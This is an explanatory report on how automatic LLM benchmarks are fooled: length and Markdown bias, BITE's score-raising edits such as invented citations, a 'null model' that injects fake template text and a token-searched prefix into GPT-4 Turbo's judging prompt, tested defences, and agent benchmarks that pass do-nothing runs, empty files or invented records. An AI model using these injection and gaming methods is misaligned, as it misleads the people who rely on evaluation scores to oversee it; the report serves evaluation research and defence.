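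AlpacaEval's designers knew that the judge favoured long answers, but they didn't correct for length because people showed similar preferences in the data they analysed. The problem grew when AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard on which developers competed. In March 2024, an open model called Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO had a raw win rate of 34.9%, ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at 29.0%. Its answers averaged 2,616 characters, compared with 1,388 for Opus, and its developers had selected each one from 16 candidates. After correcting for length, Opus had 40.4% and the Snorkel model 30.0%. Dubois and colleagues found that win rates fell most for open models tuned on preferences, which fits the suspicion that their developers had exploited the length bias, knowingly or not.

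### The length-controlled win rate

The correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. It starts with a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a probability. For each prompt x, the regression predicts the probability that the judge prefers the answer of model m to that of the baseline b:

P(m wins) = logistic(θ + φ · tanh(d/s) + ψ · γ_x),

where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The sum in brackets has three terms:

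- θ is the general advantage of m over b.
- In the length term, d is the length of m's answer minus the length of b's, and s is the standard deviation of d over all prompts. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, so that the thousandth extra word counts for less than the tenth. φ measures how strongly the judge's preference follows length.
- γ_x describes how difficult the prompt is for the baseline, and ψ how much that difficulty matters for m.

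A joint fit over all models on the leaderboard supplies the γ_x values, which then stay fixed. The program fits θ, φ and ψ for each model separately, so adding a new model doesn't change anyone else's score. To get the length-controlled win rate, it sets the length term to zero and averages the predictions over all prompts:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of logistic(θ + ψ · γ_x).

A made-up model has θ = −0.4, φ = 1, ψ = 0.5 and s = 600 characters over the full set of prompts. The calculation for two of those prompts follows.

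| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| γ_x | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Extra length d | 900 characters | 300 characters |
| Length term, tanh(d/600) | 0.905 | 0.462 |
| Sum with length | −0.4 + 0.905 + 0.3 = 0.805 | −0.4 + 0.462 − 0.3 = −0.238 |
| Predicted probability | 0.691 | 0.441 |
| Sum without length | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Predicted probability | 0.475 | 0.332 |

With length included, the predictions for these two prompts average 56.6%, and the model appears to beat the baseline. Without it, they average 40.3%.

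With this method, a model compared with itself still gets a 50% win rate, and if model m scores 40% against model b, then b scores 60% against m. Dividing the win rate by some function of length would usually break these rules.

The ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena's also rose, from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, although with so few models the improvement is only marginally significant (p = 0.07). Arena voters like long answers too, as the next subsection shows, so the better match suggests only that the judge overvalued length relative to those voters, not that length shouldn't count.

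Deliberately shortening some answers can inflate the corrected score. Dubois and colleagues kept the GPT-4 answers that were much better than the baseline's and about as long, and cut all the others down to a few characters. The shortened answers lost, leaving a raw win rate of 3.7%, but the regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. They therefore added a penalty on large values of φ, so that the fit attributes poor results to the model before length. This lowered the manipulated score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw one. An alternative correction, which averages separate win rates for longer and shorter answers, was far easier to exploit this way, with a gain of 40.8 points.

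The fit can estimate φ only if a model's answers are sometimes much longer than the baseline's and sometimes not. If they are always longer by about the same amount, d/s is large for every prompt and the length term is always close to φ, so the data determine only the sum θ + φ. The penalty keeps φ small, so most of the length advantage ends up in θ and stays in the corrected score. A fixed answer given to every question can also beat length control, as the next section describes.

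### Headings, lists and bold text

Chatbots format their answers with Markdown, a simple notation that websites display as headings, lists and bold text. In July 2024, OpenAI's small, cheap model GPT-4o-mini surprised many people by coming close to the top of Chatbot Arena. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* pointed to the model's distinctive style, full of lists and line breaks, and to frequent refusals by its rival Claude.

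The following month, the research group that ran the site introduced "style control". LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains that the Arena score comes from a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength β and predicts votes from the difference in strength. Style control adds four terms:

P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

The z values compare the two answers by length in tokens (words or pieces of words), number of lists, number of headings and number of bold passages. Each is calculated as

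(amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

and then normalised. Unlike AlpacaEval's length term, this treats differences as proportions. An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gives 0.02 before normalisation, while 40 tokens against 20 gives 0.33.

In LMSYS's regression, length had the largest coefficient (0.249), followed by lists (0.031), headings (0.024) and bold text (0.019). If one unit is a standard deviation, a voter choosing between equally strong models will pick an answer that is one standard deviation longer 56% of the time, since logistic(0.249) = 0.56. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Answers with many lists also tend to be long, so when one feature is left out, the other's coefficient can include part of its effect.

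With all four controls on, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The strengths β in the published ranking now describe how models would do if they all wrote in the same style, as measured by these four features.

Li and colleagues applied the same method to Arena-Hard-Auto, where the votes come from an LLM judge. They also tried to inflate scores by instructing three models to write in a particular way. Each cell of the table shows the ordinary score followed by the style-controlled score.

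| Instruction | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6 / 75.5 | 44.5 / 41.7 | 23.1 / 33.2 |
| As much detail as possible | 80.0 / 71.2 | 53.5 / 39.8 | 25.6 / 28.9 |
| As much Markdown as possible | 74.5 / 69.3 | 44.9 / 34.9 | 22.0 / 27.9 |
| No Markdown | 61.7 / 62.5 | 37.5 / 39.9 | 18.0 / 30.4 |

Asking for detail raised all three models' ordinary scores, including Llama's by 9 points. With style control, each model scored lower when asked for detail than it did by default. Li and colleagues conclude that manipulating length or Markdown cannot inflate the controlled scores. That seems right for simple instructions like these, but they did not search for the most effective style.

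The results also suggest that the correction is imprecise. If it removed only the effect of style, each model's scores should be about equal in every row, unless the instructions changed the content. But Llama's scores range from 34.9 to 41.7, with heavy Markdown now lowering its score by almost 7 points, and Gemini still scores 13 points lower without Markdown than it does by default. Perhaps the plain answers were worse, or perhaps the effect of formatting on the judge's ratings isn't linear, as the regression assumes. The ordinary scores support the second explanation for at least part of the gap, because using as much Markdown as possible raised only Llama's score, and only slightly, while using none lowered every model's score.

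### Is length a bias or part of quality?

A longer answer can include useful information, such as an example or a warning, that a shorter one lacks. LMSYS cites reasoning questions, where writing out the steps makes an answer both longer and better. A judge that prefers such an answer is scoring correctly. But a long answer also takes longer to read, and a developer can add words that contribute nothing.

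In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) divide the properties of an answer into those that matter for the task and those that don't. They define a judge as biased if its verdict changes systematically with the irrelevant properties while the relevant ones stay the same. Length bias is then a preference for longer answers that are no better, or worse, at the task. Showing that a judge prefers longer answers on average therefore does not establish a bias, because those answers may also be better at the task.

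A regression on leaderboard data cannot settle the matter. Suppose the judge's preference depends on information and on length itself:

preference = information + b × length,

and that longer answers tend to contain more information:

information = c × length + everything else.

Substituting the second line into the first gives a length coefficient of b + c. If the fitted coefficient is 0.5, the judge may be purely biased (b = 0.5, c = 0) or not biased at all (b = 0, c = 0.5). Both cases produce the same data and the same length-controlled win rate. Setting the length term to zero is correct in the first case, but in the second it removes credit that the longer answers earned.

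Adding a direct measure of information to the regression would help, but nobody has one that works reliably for every question. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) acknowledges the same difficulty with tone, since cheerful answers may also tend to be better.

Experiments can test whether judges favor length itself by changing length while keeping the information constant. Zheng and colleagues took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding anything new. They then inserted the rephrased list before the original, so each item appeared twice. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude preferred the padded answer in 91.3% of cases, but GPT-4 did so in only 8.7% (2 of 23). Stronger judges can evidently notice crude repetition, so their preference for longer answers may partly reflect added content. But the test is small and covers only one obvious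 form of padding.

Other evidence suggests judges do give style too much weight. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, had crowd workers, experts and LLMs rate deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of how well a model was aligned.

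In their experiment comparing brief and wordy models, Dubois and colleagues did not ask people whether GPT-4 Turbo's wordy answers were better than its standard ones. The rise from 50.0% to 64.3% may therefore include some real improvement. The adjusted figure of 51.6% assumes that users would want both answers at the same length. That assumption is reasonable for a leaderboard that developers try to climb, but a person who asks for a thorough explanation may prefer the uncorrected ranking.

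### BITE: learning which edits a judge rewards

The corrections so far deal only with features that somebody thought to count. In *Turning Bias into Bugs*, Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) built BITE, a program that looks for whatever a particular judge rewards, using only the judge's scores.

BITE can make eight kinds of edit. It can add redundant sentences, Markdown, an emoji, a cheerful tone, an irrelevant fact, an invented book citation or a claim that many others approve of the answer, or it can rearrange the answer as structured data. Starting from an ordinary answer, it repeats the following steps 25 times:

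1. It picks one of the three best versions found so far and converts the question and answer into a list of numbers, x.
2. It chooses an edit.
3. A small language model applies the edit.
4. The judge scores the new version, and the change in score becomes the reward for that edit.
5. The program updates its estimates and again keeps the three highest-scoring versions.

The second step is a bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler facing several machines must divide the coins between the one that has paid best and others that might pay more. BITE chooses the edit with the highest value of

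expected gain + α × uncertainty.

The expected gain is a weighted sum of the numbers in x, with separate weights for each edit. The uncertainty is large for edits that BITE has rarely tried on similar answers, and it shrinks with each attempt. A larger α makes the program explore more.

The team tested five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o3-mini, on prompts from AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard-Auto. They counted an attack as successful if it raised a grade by at least 1 point on a 9-point scale, or turned the verdict in the attacker's favour when the judge compared two answers. BITE succeeded in at least 65% of cases in every setting, and the paper reports a typical gain of 1 to 2 points. The table gives success rates for factual questions, where style ought to matter least.

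| Method | AlpacaEval, grades | AlpacaEval, comparisons | Arena-Hard, grades | Arena-Hard, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One general rewrite | 64.1% | 32.7% | 70.2% | 54.0% |
| Repeated general rewrites | 78.3% | 49.5% | 86.5% | 69.6% |
| Random choice of the eight edits | 94.8% | 64.7% | 91.2% | 69.3% |
| BITE | 96.0% | 69.5% | 95.8% | 76.9% |

Random edits did nearly as well as BITE, so most of the effect does not depend on the bandit algorithm. Some of the effect comes from selection. Even repeatedly rewriting answers for clarity and keeping the best version each time reversed half of the AlpacaEval comparisons. Rewriting may improve an answer, but best-of-n selection also inflates the score. The fairest estimate of what the eight edits add is therefore the difference between the second and last rows, which ranges from 7 to 20 percentage points.

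Style control, which estimates the contribution of simple features such as length and headings and subtracts it, had almost no effect. On AlpacaEval, BITE raised the average grade from 6.35 to 8.55 without style control and from 6.39 to 8.57 with it. A more flexible regression with 18 features did no better. This test adapted style control to grades and did not use Chatbot Arena's exact calculation, but the reason for the failure, that counting headings cannot correct for an invented citation, probably applies to both.

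That example also casts doubt on the claim that the edits preserve meaning. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-5 to rate how similar the edited answers were to the originals, on a scale from −1 to 1. Structured data and redundant sentences got 1.000, but the invented citations got only 0.717. A false source makes an answer worse and could harm a user who relies on it. The sample text in the instructions for the appeal to popularity is a message to the judge that 80% of previous evaluators gave the answer 10 out of 10, so this edit belongs with attacks on the evaluator. The paper doesn't give separate success rates for each edit, so the share of the gain that comes from harmless changes is unknown. No human raters compared the answers before and after editing.

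A better defence was to have another language model rewrite every answer in a plain style before the judge read it. BITE's average grade on AlpacaEval then fell from 8.55 to 6.67, close to the 6.29 that the unedited answers received after the same rewriting. On Arena-Hard, the averages were almost equal, at 5.51 for BITE and 5.45 for the unedited answers. However, rewriting adds a step and can damage good answers, and the unedited Arena-Hard answers lost 0.6 points.

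A second judge could also help. Answers that BITE had optimised for one judge often failed to inflate another's scores, because the judges' preferences differed. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, rewarded special characters, while o3-mini penalised them. But all five judges favoured longer answers, so a second judge would be a poor check on length.

### Llama 4 Maverick and human voters

Human voters are open to the same influence. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, an "experimental" version of one of them, Maverick, took second place on Chatbot Arena. Meta had tuned that version for conversation, and it wrote long, chatty answers with many emojis. Developers could download only a different version, which ranked about 32nd when the site added it. The site's operator, LMArena, said that Meta should have made the difference clearer and announced new leaderboard policies (quoted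 in Willison, 2025). The two versions may have differed in more than style, so style may not explain the whole 30-place gap. But the rankings came from human votes, so replacing an LLM judge with casual voters does not remove the problem. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes an extension of style control that also counts emojis and rates each answer's tone from very negative to very positive.

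### The leaderboards in 2026

Development of AlpacaEval has largely stopped. Beam's *tatsu-lab/alpaca_eval*, an entry in a directory of software tools, classes the project as stale, with its last code change a year earlier. AlpacaEval's documentation on PyPI, a site for distributing Python software, warns that automatic judges may favour style over factual accuracy. Researchers still use its prompts, as the BITE study did in May 2026, but the published ranking contains mostly older models.

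MT-Bench scores approached the maximum sooner, with GPT-4 already averaging 8.99 out of 10 in 2023. A year later, Li and colleagues found that MT-Bench could confidently separate only 22.6% of the pairs among 20 well-known models, compared with 87.4% for Arena-Hard-Auto. Today's models are much stronger, so most would probably score near 10.

The top models on Arena-Hard-Auto were also becoming hard to tell apart. In 2024, the top five had win rates between 77.6% and 79.3% against the March 2023 version of GPT-4, with margins of error of about 2 points. A second version of the benchmark followed in 2025. According to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, it has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, uses GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges, and still offers style control.

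Leaderboards based on human votes have adopted the same kind of correction. LMArena has published its ranking software as *Arena-Rank*, which includes an example of the style-controlled calculation. The data company Scale AI started a competing leaderboard in 2025 that controls for answer length, Markdown and loading time, according to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025).

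## A constant answer that tops the leaderboards

Corrections for length and style assume that a system attempts to answer each question. In October 2024, a system that returned the same irrelevant text for all 805 prompts took first place on AlpacaEval. Its length-controlled win rate was 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best entry the maintainers had verified. The text imitated the format of the judge's instructions, so the judge compared the wrong answers.

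### The rules

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) call a system that ignores its input a null model. Their null model stores one string and returns it for every question. (Xiaosen Zheng, who led this work at Sea AI Lab in Singapore, is not the Zheng who led MT-Bench.)

The researchers accepted two restrictions. They could not use the benchmarks' prompts to write or tune the string, and they could only send queries to the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, as any paying customer can, without seeing its internals. They did know each benchmark's template, the fixed text that surrounds the answers when the judge reads them, and their method depends on knowing it.

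### Why persuasion failed

The team first had ChatGPT write dozens of self-praising answers. One, which claimed with tick marks to meet the criteria of accuracy, relevance and completeness, got a length-controlled win rate of 0.6% on AlpacaEval. Another answer, which only told the judge to ignore its instructions and pick the null model as the winner, got 0.0%. The team also adapted three earlier methods of attacking LLM judges, including a search for strings of words that raise the score, but none got above 0.6%. Such text evidently had little effect on GPT-4 Turbo's judgments as long as it was recognisably part of an answer.

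### Imitating the template

AlpacaEval sends the judge a single message containing the user's prompt, two answers labelled m and M, and a request to name the better one. Only quotation marks, brackets and headings show where an answer stops and the benchmark's own text resumes. An answer that contains the same markers can therefore appear to end early, and the rest of it then looks like part of the benchmark. Security researchers call this prompt injection, meaning that text supplied as data works as an instruction.

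The winning string closes the quotation and adds an instruction for the judge to disregard the answers above. It then presents a fake comparison, with a new prompt that asks for no output and two empty answers, M first and m second. The result depends on the null model's position.

If the null model's answer comes second, its label is M. The last comparison in the message is then the counterfeit one, between two empty answers to an empty instruction. The answers are equally good, but GPT-4 Turbo has to pick a winner under the template, and it tends to pick the answer listed first. Here that is M, so the null model wins.

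If the null model's answer comes first, its label is m, and the reference model's real answer follows the counterfeit text under the label M. Even if that answer is excellent, it now appears to violate a request for no output. The empty answer labelled m complies with the request, so the null model wins again.

Two AlpacaEval safeguards do not prevent this. AlpacaEval randomises the order of the answers, but the string can win from either position. According to its documentation, it also awards half a win to each side when the outputs are identical. That rule does not apply here because the program compares the two submitted outputs, and the identical ones exist only inside the counterfeit comparison.

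This explanation is inferred from GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts, but a test with simpler strings supports it. The version that copied the fewest of the template's headings and phrases had a length-controlled win rate of 16.9%, compared with 38.8% for an intermediate version and 76.8% for the full imitation.

Allowing ties might weaken the trick when the null model's answer comes second. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, gave judges two identical answers and allowed ties. Three open models declared a tie for all 40 pairs of ordinary text. But when both answers were empty, one of the three, Llama-3.1-8B, named a winner in all 40 attempts. These attempts repeated a single prompt, so they amount to one observation, but the counterfeit comparison creates exactly this situation.

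The other two benchmarks each needed a different string. The Arena-Hard-Auto string included an instruction for the judge to skip writing its own solution. In MT-Bench, the judge has no second answer to compare. The string for it ended the answer early and added a new question that required nothing, so an empty reply would be a perfect response.

### Searching for a better prefix

The team then put a prefix in front of each string and tuned it by random search. The program repeats three steps:

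1. It replaces one randomly chosen token of the prefix with a random token from the vocabulary.
2. It inserts the new version into the template with several prompts and asks the judge for its verdicts.
3. It keeps the change unless the total loss is higher than the best so far.

The loss for each prompt is

loss = −ln(probability that the judge picks the null model).

Raising that probability from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers the loss from 0.51 to 0.11. AlpacaEval's judge reports probabilities, so the search can detect a small improvement before any verdict changes.

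The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public collection that does not overlap with AlpacaEval's prompts. For AlpacaEval, the team used ten prompts and 384 steps, which requires 3,840 judgements, or twice that if the program tries both answer orders. A full AlpacaEval run of 805 judgements costs less than $10, so the search probably cost no more than about $100. The resulting prefix is a gibberish mixture of code fragments and pieces of words, and the same one works for every question.

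### The scores

| Entry | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard-Auto | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best verified entry | 57.5% | 51.3% | 82.6% | 8.96 |
| Best community entry | 78.5% | 77.6% | – | – |
| Null model, structured string | 76.8% | 59.5% | 67.2% | 7.75 |
| Null model, with searched prefix | 86.5% | 76.9% | 83.0% | 9.55 |

The genuine results are those on record before October 2024. Community entries are submissions that the maintainers had not verified.

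The lead on Arena-Hard-Auto is well within the margins of error, so the null model tied for first place there. The MT-Bench comparison is also less exact than it appears, because Zheng and colleagues replaced the usual judge with GPT-4 Turbo and scored only the first of the two turns.

AlpacaEval's close correlation with Chatbot Arena was measured on real chatbots. None of them wrote answers that imitated the judge's template, so the correlation could not reveal this weakness. Similarly, ratings of ordinary compressed video could not reveal that increasing contrast raises VMAF scores.

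### How length control helped

By raw win rate, the null model would have finished just behind the best community entry, 76.9% to 77.6%. With length control, it finished 8 points ahead. Its constant answer is short, and length control attributes some of its losses to that short length when estimating how often it would have won at equal length.

If every prompt is equally difficult, the correction in effect removes a length penalty of about 0.81, since it raises the structured string's win rate from 59.5%, or logistic(0.385), to 76.8%, or about logistic(0.385 + 0.81). For a real chatbot, the correction estimates how well it would do if it wrote more. That estimate makes no sense for the null model, because a longer string would be no more informative.

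The regression fit is also unusual because the string's length never changes. The length difference therefore varies only with the reference answer, so the regression can show only whether the null model loses more often to long reference answers than to short ones. It cannot distinguish a judge that penalizes short answers from one that sometimes picks a good long answer despite the counterfeit text.

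### Open-weight judges

Zheng and colleagues repeated the AlpacaEval test with four open-weight models as the judge. The table shows length-controlled win rates, with a real chatbot, GPT-3.5 Turbo, for comparison.

| Judge | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Structured string | With searched prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 48.1% | 2.9% | 95.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 30.5% | 0.4% | 95.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 57.8% | 0.7% | 99.9% |
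| SOLAR-10.7B | 43.9% | 0.1% | 95.3% |

The structured string alone hardly worked on these judges. The researchers suggest that fake instructions can mislead a model only if it is good at following instructions, and across several judges, the string worked better on those that were better at following instructions. Another likely reason is that the researchers designed the string for GPT-4 Turbo, which tends to pick the first answer, whereas Llama-3-70B tends to pick the last.

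The search overcame this, though it ran for 8,192 steps for the Llama judges, about 21 times as many as for GPT-4 Turbo. When the team broke its rule and searched on the real test prompts, the win rates for the two Llama judges rose above 99%, so hiding the prompts gave very little protection.

A judge's agreement with human raters gave little protection either. On ordinary answers, Llama-3-70B matched the majority of human raters 68.8% of the time, almost the same as an earlier GPT-4 judge at 69.2%. It still preferred the tuned string to nearly all of GPT-4 Turbo's answers.

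Changing the judge was much more effective. When the team tested its GPT-4 Turbo strings on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the structured string's score fell from 76.8% to 13.5%. The score of the string with the searched prefix fell from 86.5% to 0.4%, so the part fitted most closely to one judge transferred worst. A second judge would have exposed this entry unless its developers had also tuned the string against that judge.

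### Defences

The paper tests several ways to block the string, including keeping the template secret. To test this, the team ran the search on four paraphrased templates, with Llama-3-8B as the judge, and then applied the result to the official template, which the search had never used. The null model still won 92.1% of the length-controlled comparisons.

Another defence filtered answers by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. The filter checked each answer in windows of 32 tokens and rejected anything with higher perplexity than every passage in GPT-4 Turbo's own answers. The structured string passed, and its win rate stayed at 76.8%. Reminding the judge to prioritise the first instruction lowered the win rate to 62.5%.

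Random changes to the text worked best. Inserting or swapping characters at a rate of 20% cut the win rate to almost zero, presumably because the altered string no longer resembled the template. But altering even 1.25% of the text in GPT-4o's genuine answers also cut its win rate to nearly zero, so the researchers rejected the method as impractical. Win rates for genuine answers might fall less if a benchmark altered the reference answers in the same way, because both sets of answers would then contain similar errors.

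In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared eight defences for judges of machine translation. The attacks added text to deliberately poor translations, and about 60% succeeded without a defence. The table shows five of the eight defences. For filters, the last column shows the share of harmless answers they let through, and for the other methods, it shows how well they preserve the judge's normal scores.

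| Defence | Attacks that still succeed | Normal judging preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the text into different tokens | 16.8% | 29.7% |
| Perplexity filter with windows | 21.7% | 40.0% |
| A language model that screens for attacks | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| Reserved markers around the answer | 59.8% | 84.1% |
| Ordinary delimiters around the answer | 61.1% | 93.4% |

Every method that stops more than a few attacks also disrupts honest evaluation. Screening by a language model is the best compromise, but it wrongly rejects a third of harmless answers, which is too many for a leaderboard. Marking off the answer fails too, which is discouraging because it seems the natural remedy for a string that fakes the end of an answer. It may do better against a null model than these figures suggest, because they include many attacks that give the judge orders or fake a line of reasoning, and those attacks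 don't need to escape from the answer.

A much simpler check would be enough to catch the null model itself. A benchmark can reject any system that gives the same answer to hundreds of different questions, though a cheat could get around this by varying the string slightly or attaching it to real answers.

### What the maintainers did

xszheng2020 (2024), in *Add NullModel to AlpacaEval*, a request on the software site GitHub signed by Xiaosen Zheng, asked for the result to appear on the public leaderboard. A maintainer, Yann Dubois, replied that he would not normally accept such an entry, though it had some value as a warning about potential problems. He assumed at first that the team had tuned the string on AlpacaEval's prompts. Tianyu Pang, a co-author, answered that they had kept to the rules, and that their submission might be more legitimate than some trained models that had seen the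 test data. Dubois accepted this explanation and added the entry on 23 October 2024, on condition that its name include the word "adversarial" and that the string be available for anyone to inspect.

The label addressed the risk that readers would mistake the entry for a good chatbot, but the request did not change how the judge scores answers. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?* reports that the null model still has the highest score in the official results file, 86.46%, while the best genuine community entry has 78.54%. The paper was well received, and Zheng and colleagues presented it as a talk at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in April 2025.

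Arena-Hard-Auto changed more, since its second version introduced new judges. The original string would probably fail with them, given how badly the strings transferred to GPT-3.5 Turbo. But someone could still search for a new string to use against the new judges.

### Judges in 2025 and 2026

Later judges are still vulnerable to related attacks. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet mark some fixed replies with no content as correct. Li and colleagues tested 15 attacks on judges including GPT-5 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and found that reasoning models were not consistently harder to fool.

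The strongest attack in that study combined several simple tricks in one fixed text. In translation tests with four judges, it raised the grade of a poor translation in 94.6% of cases, counting any rise, however small. When the judge compared the poor translation with a good reference, it failed to choose the reference 51.1% of the time, including comparisons it would have got wrong without the attack. Attacks that search for strings of tokens mostly did not carry over to other judges, which matches the null model's result with GPT-3.5 Turbo. However, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports success rates of 50.5% to 62.6% when attacks on one open model were reused on another, so a second judge is not always a reliable safeguard. Combining defences helped in that study but did not solve the problem.

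*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested judges that had all been told to ignore claims about grading. A note addressed to the evaluator still reversed 77.3% of the verdicts that the small model Qwen3.5-4B had previously got right. Adding false citations changed about 30% of the verdicts of every judge that writes out its answer, including larger models such as Anthropic's Opus with extended reasoning.

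These studies test other attacks, mostly on answers with some content, so they do not show how a null model would score with the best judges of late 2026. But they make it unlikely that better models have removed the underlying weakness, because the judge still receives its instructions and the answers as one stream of text.

### Would a human reader notice?

The null model's file contains gibberish followed by scraps of a form, and Zheng and colleagues accept that human evaluators would give it a win rate of zero. They say the string is only a proof of concept and that a determined cheat could use a language model to write subtler ones. This is their reply to the objection that the experiment is a curiosity because no company could promote a chatbot that talks nonsense.

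The paper's results support this only in part. In the tests with open-weight judges, the researchers attached the string to real answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the win rate started high and climbed above 90%. A company could remove the string before selling such a chatbot, but anyone who read the submitted answers would still find it. The natural-sounding texts, which a reader might have overlooked, scored under 1%, and the simplified imitations lost most of the effect. The paper does not demonstrate a string that is both inconspicuous and strong enough to put an empty answer at the top of a leaderboard.

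A cheat rarely needs a manipulation as strong as the null model's, though. The edits that BITE found, such as a cheerful tone or redundant sentences, look like ordinary writing and still raised the grades of real answers. The five best community entries that Klu lists for AlpacaEval are within 4 percentage points of one another, so a developer with a good chatbot could gain several places from a far weaker manipulation. The objection also holds only if somebody reads the answers, and developers use automatic benchmarks largely to avoid reading them.

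## Trivial systems that pass automatic checks

A system can pass some automatic checks without an attack like the null model's, whose string had to mislead an LLM judge. An empty run passes because it contains nothing that these checks count as a failure. A program that did nothing passed 38% of one set of customer-service tasks for AI agents, slightly more than an agent built on GPT-4o.

### How τ-bench grades an agent

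τ-bench tests language models as customer-service agents. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes records with software tools, and has to follow a written company policy. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), the airline tasks involve bookings, cancellations and upgrades, while the retail tasks involve orders, returns and exchanges.

When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. *Counsel* (2026) explains that the program also checks whether the agent's replies to the customer contain every required piece of text, such as a price. The agent passes only if both checks succeed.

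This check works well on tasks done incorrectly. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) took a successful run from the benchmark's published records and fed altered versions to the official scoring program. The original scored 1. A version with one wrong database entry and another with a wrong answer to the customer both scored 0.

The trouble comes from tasks in which the agent should change nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, describe one in which a customer asks to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the ticket, find that it is non-refundable and refuse. The correct final database is therefore identical to the starting one, and the task requires no particular text. The grading rule gives these results:

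| What the agent does | Final database | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the ticket, refuses and explains why | unchanged | pass |
| Ends the conversation without a word | unchanged | pass |
| Promises a refund but never issues it | unchanged | pass |
| Cancels the flight and issues the refund | changed | fail |

The task catches agents that give in to the customer, but a correct refusal gets the same score as doing nothing or making a false promise. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* describes the database comparison as a rigorous criterion that captures whether the agent understood the task. This is fair for tasks that require a change, but an agent can pass the refund task without reading the request.

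### Scores for doing nothing

Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returns immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. The GPT-4o agent passed 35% of the airline tasks. There are 50 airline tasks, so the do-nothing agent passes 19, only one or two more than the GPT-4o agent.

An agent that outputs the entire database passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. It leaves the database unchanged, which is the correct outcome for some tasks. It also passes a few tasks that require a short piece of text such as "4", because the program only checks whether the text appears somewhere in the replies, and a complete dump of the data is likely to contain it.

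The do-nothing agent looks even better on pass^k, which τ-bench also reports. Pass^k measures reliability as the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at a task. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task has a pass^5 of 0.8⁵, or 33%. The do-nothing agent behaves identically every time, so its pass^k is 38% for every k.

Free passes also make the scores of real agents harder to interpret, because agents with very different faults can get the same score. An agent that passes 30 of the 50 airline tasks scores 60%. If it passes all 19 no-change tasks, it completes only 11 of the 31 tasks that require a change, or 35%. If it passes just 10 of the no-change tasks, perhaps because it grants refunds too readily, it completes 20 of the 31, or 65%.

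Zhang and colleagues later found that an empty run passes 5 of the 115 retail tasks, or 4.3%, because those five require neither a database change nor any text. This doesn't conflict with the 38%, since they did not test the airline tasks, where refusal is the correct outcome far more often.

Their figure is still slightly below the 6% that Zhu and colleagues gave for retail, which is about seven tasks. Both teams state the same condition for a free pass, so that cannot explain the gap. The tasks may have changed between the two audits, or the teams may have run the empty agent differently. The discrepancy hardly matters for retail, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 11 of 15 retail tasks in a small test by Zhang and colleagues, well above either figure.

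### Empty submissions

Agents that have to produce a file or a report can also get credit for an empty one. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited records of agent runs from 15 benchmarks, mostly with Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent. One task, from the benchmark WildClawBench, was to summarise a book chapter. The agent read the file and stopped without writing anything. WildClawBench's validity check marked the submission invalid, but the scoring program still gave it full marks.

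Shao and colleagues measure this inflation by subtracting the score the work deserved from the score it received. Here the difference was 1.00, the largest possible. They found no sign that the agent had tried to exploit the scoring, so the fault was the benchmark's alone. This is a single case from a set of runs the team had already picked out as suspicious, so it doesn't show how often this error occurs in WildClawBench.

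Zhang and colleagues' own benchmark, ComtradeBench, shows how an agent can accumulate points without submitting any records. The agent has to collect trade records from an unreliable data service, remove duplicates and submit a clean list. The scoring program awards points under six headings. Under "correctness", it compares the number of records submitted with the number the agent says it submitted, so an agent that submits none and reports zero passes this check. Under "robustness", it rewards a log entry about retrying a failed request, whether or not the retry retrieved any data.

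An empty file with tidy documentation scored 0.648 out of 1. A file of invented records scored 0.987, the same score as the correct records.

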